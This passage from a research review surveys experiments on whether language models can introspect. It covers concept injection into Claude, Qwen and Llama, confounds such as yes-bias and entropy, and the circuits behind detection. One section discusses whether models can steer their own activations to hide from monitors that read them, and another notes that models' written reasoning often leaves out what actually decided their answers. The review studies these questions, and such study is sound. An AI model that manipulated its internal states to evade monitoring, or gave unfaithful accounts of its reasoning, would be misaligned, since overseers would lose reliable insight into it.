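| Probe on subject and false answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Probe on true and false answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes pick up how common a name is, since models have learned more about famous things and are harder to talk out of what they have learned. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the probes could learn from up to 450 examples and the models from only 30. Still, the names contain enough information to do the task. This doesn't show that the models relied on the names, but it means their success isn't evidence that they used anything more.

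Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues have two results that are harder to dismiss. They selected 356 cases where Gemma's and Llama's dominance scores disagreed, and asked each model to predict both its own scores and the other's. Each model predicted its own scores better. It isn't obvious why this would happen if the models were only learning a pattern in the names. But Gemma and Llama are unrelated models, so the similarity confound applies. A name that is familiar to Llama may be less familiar to Gemma, and each model's familiarity with the names would fit its own scores best, so it would be better to compare two nearly identical models.

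They also injected an activation that encoded the false answer, without changing the text. Gemma then predicted a "high" score for that answer 47% of the time, up from 17%, whereas injecting an unrelated name barely changed its predictions. So the reports do depend on the activations. Singh and colleagues reply that if the model computes its prediction from the names, changing its representation of a name will change the prediction too. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues largely agree, writing that ordinary processing of the injected content could produce the same shift without a separate process that monitors it.

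Their last piece of evidence is that Llama was more likely to follow an instruction about whom to trust when its beliefs conflicted, meaning that both answers were strong in its activations. When told to trust the user, it accepted the false answer in 53% of high-conflict cases and 39% of low-conflict ones. When told to trust itself, it accepted the false answer in 7% and 11%. This could mean that Llama detects the conflict and relies more on the instruction as a result. But the instruction could also have more effect because the two answers are close in strength, without Llama monitoring the conflict, just as a small push moves a pair of scales most when the two sides are nearly equal.

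### Controlling a hidden score

If models could deliberately change their activations, they might be able to hide from monitors that read them. Ji-An and colleagues reported that models have some of this control. When they asked models to imitate sentences with a given label, the activations moved in the intended direction. The effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence instead of letting the model write its own.

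Aoki and colleagues object that the goal was obvious from the examples. A model that writes a kind sentence will have "kind" activations without any special control over them. Even when the researchers supplied the text, the model might have been planning a kind sentence of its own, which could show up in the activations.

They therefore designed a game that hides the goal. The model has to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. It receives a score from 0 to 100 after each turn and is told to make the score as high as possible. The score is based on a probe's estimate, p, of the probability that the model's activations are positive in sentiment. In one version of the game the score is 100p, in another it is 100 − 100p, and in a third it is random. Nothing in the conversation indicates what the score measures, so an outsider who reads it can't work out the goal.

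In the sentiment version, activations became more positive over the 50 turns whether the score rewarded positivity, punished it or was random. Aoki and colleagues then compared the two opposite scoring rules across four models, three subjects, five layers and two measures. The difference was statistically significant and in the right direction in 45 of the 120 combinations. Most of these were in the sentiment task and the smaller of the two Qwen models, and every effect was small (less than half a standard deviation).

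This is weak evidence that models lack such control, as Aoki and colleagues recognise. They designed the task so that success would show privileged control, but a model could fail it for many reasons. The probes were right only 73% of the time, so the scores were noisy. The models also always chose their highest-scoring token, which left little variation from turn to turn to learn from. Human brain activity, by contrast, fluctuates constantly.

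The result also doesn't contradict the finding that Claude can think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, because Claude was told what to think about, while the model in Aoki and colleagues' game had to discover it.

### Explaining how it got the answer

Ji-An and colleagues describe a study in which Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Several mechanisms contributed to the right answer, 95, including one that responded to sums near 92. When asked how it had done the calculation, the model described steps that didn't match these mechanisms and left out the one for sums near 92. A schoolbook account, such as adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, would describe a correct way to add the numbers but not how the model added them.

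The same model accurately described a different calculation. When asked to take the square root of 0.64, multiply it by 5 and round down, it reported the intermediate steps it had used. Ji-An and colleagues take the two cases to mean that models can sometimes monitor their computations, though not reliably.

A simpler explanation is that the model may have described the usual method for each calculation. That description happened to match the steps the network took for the square root, but not for the addition. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the accurate report is not evidence of introspection, because anyone who knew the method would have given the same report.

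Some models reason in writing before they answer, and researchers can test whether that reasoning accurately explains the answer by planting a hint. They ask the same question with and without "Hint: B" attached. If the model answers B only when the hint is there, the hint made the difference, and an accurate explanation would mention it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models' explanations systematically left out what had determined their answers. A model may leave out the hint because it has no information about the hint's effect, or because it has learned that good explanations don't mention hints.

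*Looking Inward* avoids this ambiguity by asking for a prediction instead of an explanation. The researchers trained models to predict whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would make them change an answer. Llama predicted its own changes of mind with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, scored 76.5%. Llama had learned something true about how easily it is influenced, but GPT-4o could learn it just as well.

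A model that writes out its reasoning may still lack simple self-knowledge. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, can't tell how long its own reasoning is, according to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how models monitor themselves. The model could in principle work out the length from the text, without access to its activations.

### Training a model to explain itself

If models don't explain their computations accurately by default, they might learn to. Li, Guo and colleagues used standard interpretability tools to produce correct answers to three kinds of question about Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned models to give those answers:

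- What does this feature respond to? A feature is a direction in the activations, and one that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" would have the description "city names".
- What would happen to the output if a researcher replaced this activation with one from another text? For example, the researcher might give the model "Paris is the capital of" but insert an activation from "Rome is the capital of".
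- Would the answer change without this part of the prompt? The part might be a planted hint.

They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B and several other models on the same task. Llama 3.1 8B generally explained itself better than the other models explained it, even when they were larger. The table shows results for the first kind of question. The score for new features is a judge's rating of how closely each description matched the correct one. The score for whole activations is the correlation, times 100, between where a direction was active and where its description implied it would be.

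| Model that explains Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with help in translating activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without this help | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| No explainer, copies the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

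The most closely related models explain the model about as well as it explains itself. Llama 3 8B, the earlier version of the same model, gets nearly identical scores. Song, Mahowald and Hu found the same pattern for grammar, and Li, Guo and colleagues also report that models explain a target better the more they resemble it. So the advantage extends to any model that represents things in much the same way.

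The results for the 70-billion-parameter model suggest that much of the outsider's disadvantage came from converting activations between the two models' formats. The larger model's activations are longer lists of numbers than the smaller model's, so the researchers had to add a layer to convert them. When they trained this layer in advance to match the two models' activations, the score for whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8.

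This also helps explain why a model needs so few examples to learn to describe itself. Llama 3.1 8B matched the copying method in the last row of the table with 0.8% of the training data. It already uses these directions whenever it processes text, so it only has to learn to put them into words, while a different model also has to learn their format.

This is good news for developers, since a copy of a model could become an efficient tool for interpreting the original, but it is limited evidence of introspection. Li, Guo and colleagues trained the copy that gave the explanations but left the target model unchanged, and they acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. They also gave the copy each direction as part of its input and asked what the direction meant, so the copy never had to detect anything about its own processing.

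## Can a model detect a concept inserted into its activations?

In a concept injection experiment, the model has to detect something about its own processing. Researchers add a steering vector for a concept, such as bread, to the activations while the model reads a question, and then ask whether it notices anything. The text never mentions bread and is the same with or without the injection, so an outsider who reads only the text can do no better than guess. Morris and Plunkett worried that fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour and its self-description separately, and they think concept injection does more than other designs to rule this out.

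### The procedure

Jack Lindsey introduced the method in late 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It works as follows:

1. The researcher records the residual stream at one layer just before the model answers "Tell me about bread". Other words give an average a̅, and the concept vector is v = a(bread) − a̅.
2. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that they can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half the trials. The prompt includes a reply from the model, "Ok."
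3. The researcher announces "Trial 1", asks "Do you detect an injected thought?" and asks what the thought is about, if there is one.
4. From just before the words "Trial 1" to the end of the model's reply, the researcher changes the activation at that same layer n and every position t from hₙ(t) to hₙ(t) + αv. The strength α is usually 2 or 4.
5. On control trials, α is 0 and everything else stays the same.

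Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges the replies. A reply counts as a success only if it says "yes" before mentioning the concept, names the right concept, and makes sense throughout.

The order matters because the vector also makes the model more likely to say "bread". A model that has just said "bread" for no reason could infer from its own reply that something is wrong, but so could anyone else reading it. In one trial that Lindsey counts as a failure, Claude denied detecting anything and went on, "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters - wait, that's odd". It then correctly reported an injected thought about amphitheatres.

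### How often Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Neither reported an injected thought in 100 control trials, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Other Claude models did worse, and among them the more capable models weren't reliably better.

In one successful trial, the vector came from the difference between a prompt in capital letters and an ordinary one. Opus 4.1 immediately said it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, which it connected with loudness or shouting. It also said the thought stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that details like this may be confabulated, since the experiment can confirm only that there was an injection and what it was about.

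If the injection is weak, Claude usually doesn't detect it. If it is too strong, the concept dominates Claude's output, and Claude may say that "fruits and vegetables are good for me" or produce gibberish. At moderate strengths, Claude sometimes denies the injection in a response that shows the concept's influence, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Claude failed to detect a few concepts at strengths that were enough for others. It did best with abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "betrayal".

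Lindsey also injected vectors that didn't stand for any known concept. Opus 4.1 noticed no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it noticed only 9 in 100. Reversed concept vectors, −v, worked about as well as the originals at strength 4. For both kinds, Claude named words with no apparent pattern, including "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Nobody knows what these vectors represent in the model, so the guesses could in principle be right. Lindsey suspects that they are confabulations, so Claude may have detected the injection but misidentified it.

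Models detect injections much better when the prompt explains what to look for. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies seemed to reflect the injected concept. A model that can detect an injection when told what to look for may not volunteer that anything is wrong in ordinary use.

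Post-training also affects the results. Base models fairly often claimed to detect a thought when none had been injected, and none of them reported real injections at a rate higher than its rate of false alarms. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also had many false alarms, but those of three older models reported real injections much more often than they gave false alarms. The ordinary versions of some older models were reluctant to take part in such exercises, so they may have answered "no" even when they had detected something.

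### Thoughts, text and intentions

Lindsey made the bread vector by having Claude read about bread, so injecting it might make Claude believe it had read the word again. To check, Lindsey injected the vector on the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked Claude either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. A judge matched the named word to one of ten options, so a random guess had a 10% chance of being correct. All the Claude models performed both tasks well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

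So an injected concept can be available to Claude without replacing what it has read. This result is weaker evidence of introspection than the first experiment, because a tendency to say "bread" is enough to answer the question about the word. It is also fragile, since the Opus models did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

In a third experiment, Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether Claude had meant to say that, without asking it to look for anything in its activations. Claude normally said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the bread vector while Claude was reading the sentence, Claude was more likely to say that it had meant it, and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. This is much like what people did when they explained why they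 preferred a face they had rejected.

Claude must have used activations from before its answer to judge whether it meant "bread", because the conversation was identical with and without the injection. If Claude had only reread the conversation and estimated how likely it was to give that answer, its judgment would have been the same in both cases. The timing of the injection mattered, since an injection after the answer didn't have a similar effect. The content mattered too, which Lindsey tested by comparing the results with injections of a random other concept.

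It is less clear that those activations represented an intention. The vector may have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, so that Claude judged the word against a distorted reading of the text. Lindsey checked whether Claude could still copy the sentence, but this would catch only severe distortion. Either way, the injection worked best just over halfway through the network, earlier than in the first two experiments, so a single mechanism probably doesn't explain all three.

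The fourth experiment tested whether models could control their activations, rather than detect changes to them. Claude wrote out a sentence while following an instruction to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Lindsey measured how strongly the model represented the word by taking the cosine of the angle between its activations and the aquarium vector. Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but usually still represented it to some degree when told not to.

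Promising a reward ("If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded") had about the same effect as giving an instruction ("Think about aquariums"), whereas mentioning that the user often thinks about aquariums had little or no effect. In the Claude 3 models, the concept was still present in the last layer, where it could affect the next word, but in Opus 4.1 it had faded by then. Lindsey notes that such control may not require introspection, since a model could follow the instruction without representing that it is doing so.

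### Something changed, but what?

Anthropic does not let outsiders inject vectors into Claude, so other researchers have turned to open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment on two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They tested 821 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50, and varied the layer and strength of the injection. They ran over 61,000 trials on Qwen and 26,000 on Llama.

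| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Said "yes" after an injection, worst to best layer | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Also named the right concept, worst to best layer | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| Said "yes" with no injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The percentages in the first two rows exclude garbled and irrelevant replies and are averages over several injection strengths. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials, but with so few trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. Even that rate is far too low to explain why Qwen said "yes" to more than half of the injections at its best layer.

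The models were much better at detecting an injection than at naming the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the mechanism behind a "yes" answer is content-agnostic, meaning it detects that something is unusual but not what. They attribute correct naming to the vector's continuing effect on the model's output, which makes the model more likely to talk about that concept.

Their first piece of evidence is the models' wrong guesses. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which makes up about 0.003% of the words in a collection of film and television subtitles. "Dog" was next, with 6%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Llama's were too, and they were also more common. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean".

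The grading weakens this argument somewhat. The judge had to count any related guess as correct, including "hamburger" for "food", so every guess marked wrong was unrelated to the concept by definition. The models still did poorly, though, since their rate of correct naming stayed below 14% even with these near misses counted as correct.

The most common wrong guess for both Qwen and Llama was "apple". Qwen treats "apple" as the standard example of a word, which would explain its guesses. When asked to "Name a word", it gives "apple" a probability of 97%. Llama gives it only 0.01% and prefers "Cloud", and Lederman and Mahowald can't explain why it also guesses "apple" so often.

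They then tried to change naming without changing detection. In the priming experiment, they replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with the name of the concept, so the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. Without an injection, this never led either model to report an injection, which suggests the models weren't relying on oddities in their own text. With an injection, priming improved naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection. In Llama, the largest gains were 9.3 and 7.8.

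This shows that a model's guess can come from the conversation. But priming also improved detection, and the difference in Llama was small, so the result doesn't cleanly separate the two abilities.

In another experiment, the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the user's question, so that it didn't affect the reply directly. Qwen said "yes" about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. This fits the idea that the "yes" comes from something that happened while Qwen was reading, and the name from the injection continuing while it was writing. But at layers 20 to 40, which include those with the best evidence of genuine detection, stopping early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept.

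The timing of the replies is more persuasive. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct names came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35. The "yes" was often clear from the first word. So Qwen seems to say that it detects something, then guess "apple" unless the vector has had enough time to push it towards the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may notice a real effect and then make up a plausible story about its content.

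One study points the other way. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, report that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters can detect that a concept was injected into an earlier part of the conversation and also identify which one. The measure of identification is mutual information, which is how much the model's answer reduces uncertainty about the concept:

I(C; R) = Σ p(c, r) log₂ [ p(c, r) / (p(c) p(r)) ]

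Here c is the injected concept and r is the one recovered from the model. One bit is roughly the information needed to rule out half of the candidates. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. The model reached 0.61 bits, and 1.05 bits when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work.

The same information in the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model still denied the injection in its replies, and the evidence of detection came from its internal layers.

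Lederman and Mahowald reply that this design can't separate two reasons why the right concept might become more likely. The model might recognise the concept as something injected into it, or the injection might just make the concept more active, as any steering does. This seems a fair objection to the claim about identification, but their own hypothesis is also hard to refute, because any success at naming the concept can be attributed to steering. A better test would require the model to use the content of the injected thought in a way that steering alone wouldn't produce, such as saying whether two injected thoughts are related.

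### A tendency to say "yes"

A model might say "yes" after an injection just because the vector makes it more agreeable, without having detected anything. Lindsey tested this by asking Claude unrelated questions that it normally answers "no", and the same injections didn't increase the number of "yes" answers.

The model might also claim to detect a thought because it is inclined to talk about bread and the claim gives it a chance to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that Claude could talk about a concept of its choice if it said "no". Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

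Lederman and Mahowald also found no general tendency to say "yes". They asked 20 questions such as "Do penguins live at the North Pole?", with 750 injections for each. Of the questions Qwen answered "no" without an injection, only "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" produced many "yes" answers (22.7%), which may be related to Qwen's tendency to mention apples. In Llama, the exception was a question about whether snakes have eyelids.

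Questions that resembled the original more closely produced more worrying results. The researchers told Qwen that on half the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. They injected an ordinary concept vector instead. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen claimed to feel its hands in 29% of usable replies. The researchers also asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen always said no without an injection, but said yes 16.3% of the time with one at the same layer and strength.

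Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than hands or cows at these layers, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real detection remains. But the controls suggest that a good share of its "yes" answers have another cause. The prompt's wording seems to encourage a "yes", and the injection makes Qwen more susceptible to that wording.

Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen a transcript of the experiment with a different model and asked whether that model had received an injection, while injecting the vector into Qwen itself. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, but at many layers it said "yes" about as often as it did when asked about itself. Its reports about itself at those layers are therefore poor evidence of introspection.

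At the earlier layers, Qwen said "yes" much more often about itself than about another model. Lederman and Mahowald originally took this as a sign that Qwen had direct access to its own states. Then they noticed that the prompt about the other model was longer. When they wrote a long prompt about Qwen itself, the "yes" answers fell to a similar level, so length seemed to explain the difference. With a short prompt about another model, called Chat, the rate rose a lot, though it often remained significantly below Qwen's rate for itself. These results depend heavily on details of the prompt, and Lederman and Mahowald say in the paper that they now have less confidence in direct access.

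A bias towards "yes" can't explain success on questions that aren't yes-or-no. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports that when researchers injected a vector into one of ten sentences, models could identify the sentence with up to 88% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. They could also tell which of two injections was stronger 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Both abilities appeared only with injections in early layers and fell to chance with injections in later ones. Neither task requires the model to identify the concept, which fits the content-agnostic account. This is probably the best evidence that some open models can detect injections.

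### A less certain "no"

An injection could also work by making the model less sure of its answer. Entropy measures how spread out a model's output probabilities are:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is lowest when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Without an injection, a model asked whether it detects one gives nearly all the probability to "no". If an injected vector disrupts the model's calculations and flattens the distribution, "yes" will become more likely even though no part of the model has detected the injection.

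*Introspection or entropy?* tests this kind of explanation on open models. If a model reads its own state, an injection should favour "yes" mainly on the question about injected thoughts, whereas an injection that only distorts the output should cause a similar shift on unrelated factual questions. The essay concludes that current open models meet neither Lindsey's condition of internality nor that of metacognitive representation.

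A fair comparison has to look at the probabilities as well as the answers. Suppose the score for "no" is higher than the score for "yes" by d. If these are the only two options, the probability of "yes" is

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + eᵈ)

Let d be the log-odds of the model answering "no" rather than "yes". A model that is fairly sure it detects nothing might have d = 4.6, which makes "yes" 1% likely. If an injection halves d, this rises to about 9%. For the question about penguins, d might be 13.8, which makes "yes" one in a million, and halving d raises this only to 0.1%. The same disturbance would produce a noticeable number of "yes" answers to the first question and hardly any to the second, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had detected the injection. Lindsey's control is open to this objection unless Claude was equally sure of its answers to both kinds of question.

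Lederman and Mahowald avoid the problem by using the logit lens to measure the ratio of "yes" to "no" inside the network. On the unrelated questions, injection mostly left the ratio unchanged or lowered it. On the question about injected thoughts, the ratio rose steeply in the middle layers, even in trials where the model went on to answer "no". Higher entropy would have raised the ratio on both kinds of question. It also couldn't have made "yes" more likely than "no", yet Qwen answered "yes" slightly more than half the time at its best layer. So higher entropy alone is unlikely to explain the results for these two models, though it may well contribute, and smaller models may behave differently.

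### A sense that something is odd

Even if a model registers something when researchers inject a concept, it might not register that anyone has changed its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with an injection was unusual and every trial without one was normal, so a model that could detect only whether its current state was unusual would get the same score as one that could detect interference.

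Singh and colleagues separated these possibilities with a third kind of trial, which they call the "gaslight" condition. They left the activations alone but began the prompt by telling the model "You are obsessed with X", and that everything it wanted to say had to do with X. This should push the model towards X much as a steering vector would, but through the text.

Singh and colleagues first gave the models only Lindsey's two options, an injected thought or nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B seldom reported injections on normal trials and often detected real ones. They point out that by this measure, Llama would be much better at introspection than Claude. But both models also reported an injected thought when the obsession came from the prompt rather than an injection. Gemma 3 27B mostly reproduced Lindsey's result too, while Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported anything.

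This alone isn't very damaging, because the models couldn't say that the prompt was responsible. The researchers therefore gave the models three options: no intervention, an intervention through the text, or an intervention on the activations. Llama did about as well as guessing and mostly chose the activations. Qwen3 strongly favored no intervention and failed to tell the other two apart. Gemma also failed. With every wording the researchers tried, any model that passed the two-way test failed the three-way one.

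Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. If so, the term "steering awareness", which some researchers use, would be too strong, because the model would be detecting that something is irregular without identifying it as steering.

But telling an injection from a strange prompt isn't the same as introspection. A woman can know that a song is stuck in her head without knowing where she heard it. Singh and colleagues accept this, and note that a genuine monitor might represent a state's content without representing its origin. The reverse is also possible, as in their example of a rule that checks only the norm. So the three-way test refutes a claim about what the models detect, but doesn't show how they detect it.

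General sensitivity to irregularity is compatible with at least some of what Lindsey claimed. Lindsey suggests that a simple mechanism could be an anomaly detector that responds when activations differ from what would be expected in context. The model's report would still depend on its internal state, since the text is the same whether or not a concept is inserted. The dispute is about whether the detector also represents that state as the model's own, which Singh and colleagues require but nobody has shown.

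Opus 4.1 detected concept vectors at strength 2 more often than random vectors that were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. A detector that only measured the size of the disturbance would have detected the random vectors more often. The model's detector must therefore be more sensitive to some directions than to others, as if it responded to meaningful thoughts that didn't belong in the conversation.

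### A review after one year

By December 2026, there were enough of these experiments for Derek Shiller to review them in *LLM Introspection* (2026), written for Eleos AI, an organisation that studies whether AI systems might have morally relevant experiences. Shiller, whose suggestion had earlier led to one of Lindsey's controls, reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection.

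Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, which generally undermines the case for it. This conclusion rests on Shiller's stated assumption that we shouldn't take for granted that current training is likely to produce introspection. Someone who expects introspection to emerge as models improve could reasonably be less sceptical after seeing the same experiments.

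The review also examines how accurate reports relate to the way models describe themselves. Developers have trained many models to play a character that denies having mental states. When a model says "I'm an AI and have no thoughts", it is describing what kind of thing it is, which shows little about whether it detected the vector. Such denials could hide a real ability to detect it. They could also make a model look more careful than it is, because a model that always denies having thoughts will never raise a false alarm. This may partly explain why false alarms are so rare in Lindsey's experiments and in the replications, and it makes their rarity less impressive.

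Shiller doesn't claim to have settled whether Claude introspects. The models most likely to introspect are those that only their developers can inspect, and an alternative to introspection that explains the results in Llama or Qwen may not explain them in those models. In the J-space experiments, Claude reported an inserted concept 54% of the time, well above the 20% that Lindsey found, though the methods differed. But Shiller argues that, since open models can produce similar results for other reasons, researchers with access to the leading models now need to show that theirs are different.

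Existing tests could cover much of this. Researchers at Anthropic could inject vectors into a current Claude model and ask whether it feels its hands, whether another model has received an injection, and whether an obsession came from the prompt or from its activations. If the prompts were of equal length and Claude still answered "yes" mainly when the question was about its own activations and "yes" was correct, that would be much better evidence than anyone has found in an open model.

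## What mechanism produces these detections, and can training improve it?

A model's answers can't show how it arrived at them, so researchers have looked for the mechanism inside open models. Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues give the most detailed account in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a project that Lindsey advised. They repeated Lindsey's first experiment on Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. At the best layer and injection strength, Gemma reported an injection in about 39% of trials and gave no false alarms. On their account, the model answers "no" by default, and an injection suppresses that default.

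### A default "no"

Gemma has 62 layers, and the researchers injected the concepts at layer 37. They then replaced the output of each later feed-forward network, one at a time, with its average output in trials without an injection. At layer 45, this lowered detection from 39% to 24%, more than at any other layer. Doing the same to whole attention layers had little effect.

To see what layer 45 was doing, they used transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward network with a large set of more interpretable features. For each feature f, they estimated how much it pushed the answer towards "yes":

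score(f) = activation(f) × [w_f · (u_yes − u_no)]

Here w_f is the direction that the feature adds to the residual stream, and u_yes and u_no are the directions that raise the scores of the two answers. The researchers took the 200 features with the most negative scores as candidates for what they call gates.

The strongest gate is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger in either direction along the vector. Many gates are also active around negative answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers left the injection in place but reset the gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected trials into normal ones, Gemma reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore explain much of the effect but not all of it. The 200 features that pushed hardest towards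 "yes" made almost no difference.

A single transcoder feature can't produce an upside-down V, so the researchers looked for earlier features, called evidence carriers, that suppress the gates. These are most common just after the injection, and each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in one particular direction. Some relate to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others normally respond to interjections or changes of direction in informal writing. There are hundreds of thousands of candidates, and no small group has much effect, but resetting all of them roughly doubled the activity of the strongest gate. Different concepts activate different carriers, which suppress the same gates.

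A simpler explanation is that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that favours "yes". One direction explains a good part of the difference between concepts that Gemma detects and those it misses, but the rest of the vector matters about as much. If only that direction mattered, then for any two concepts A and B, at most one of the vectors A − B and B − A could trigger a report, because they point in opposite directions. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma detected fairly often, both vectors triggered reports 23.3% of the time.

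### Naming the concept

Macar and colleagues consider naming the injected concept less interesting than detecting the injection, because steering alone can produce the right word. To report an injection, the model has to detect that its state doesn't fit the context.

They tested naming separately by writing the start of Gemma's reply, up to "The thought is about", and letting it finish. Gemma was best at naming concepts injected in late layers but best at detecting those injected in middle layers, perhaps because the carriers and gates come after that point. Resetting the gates cut detection by three-quarters but lowered naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that a model can detect an injection without access to its content. The mechanisms for detection and naming seem to overlap somewhat, since for injections in the middle-to-late layers, Gemma was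 better at naming the concepts it detected more often.

### What post-training adds

The base version of Gemma reported detecting an injection in 42.3% of control trials and about equally often in trials with an injection. Its main gate still shows a much weaker upside-down V, so the paper's summary is slightly too strong in saying that the circuit is absent from base models.

To find out which part of post-training matters, the researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published a copy from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good replies, OLMo still had many false alarms and couldn't tell real injections from controls. It became able to tell them apart after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers then trained the supervised fine-tuned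 copy themselves on 5,000 pairs.

| Training added to the supervised version | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |
| Imitation of the preferred replies only | −13.5 |

The contrast between better and worse replies seems to matter more than their subject, since every subject area worked to some extent by itself and no single area was necessary. The ability therefore seems to be a side effect of ordinary preference training. Perhaps such training teaches a model not to make unsupported claims, and an injection then counts as support, but Macar and colleagues don't know how DPO produces the gates.

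A base model may already have the information that the gates use. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) measured the information in a network separately from the network's ability to report it. The researchers gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into one, and asked the model which one had changed. They also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the model's activations. Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. For the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%.

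So even without post-training, a model can report where an injection was. This is compatible with Macar and colleagues' result, because asking where the injection was assumes there was one. The model only has to pick the sentence that stands out most, whereas to answer "yes" or "no" it must also decide how unusual a state has to be to count as an injection. Post-training may mainly supply that threshold.

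The probe also found the right sentence 37.2% of the time in an untrained network, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. So the architecture alone carries some information about the injection forward, and a model that learns to report this information may be unable to report anything else about its processing. The finished base model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues injected the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

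### Gates and routers

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied both the mechanism and whether training can improve it. They showed models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the word where the injection occurred, or "none". They took the answer from the model's scores for the first token of its reply, so its own words couldn't influence the answer and nobody had to judge a free-form response.

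They tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using six sets of labels. On average, the models located between 44% and 66% of the injections, compared with about 10% expected from guessing. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of control trials. But when the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama gave a false alarm in 87% of control trials.

The researchers then copied the outputs of attention heads between trials with and without an injection. Changing the outputs of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers changed whether a model reported a position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer helped determine which position it reported. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3%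 to 5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads to normal, the models answered "none" much more often, even if the router heads still carried the position.

These differ from the gates that Macar and colleagues found, which are in feed-forward networks and promote "no". The difference in tasks may explain why attention heads matter in only one of the studies. To say which word changed, a model has to move information from that word to the end of the prompt, and only attention can do that. In Lindsey's procedure, the researcher also injects the vector at the positions where the model writes its answer.

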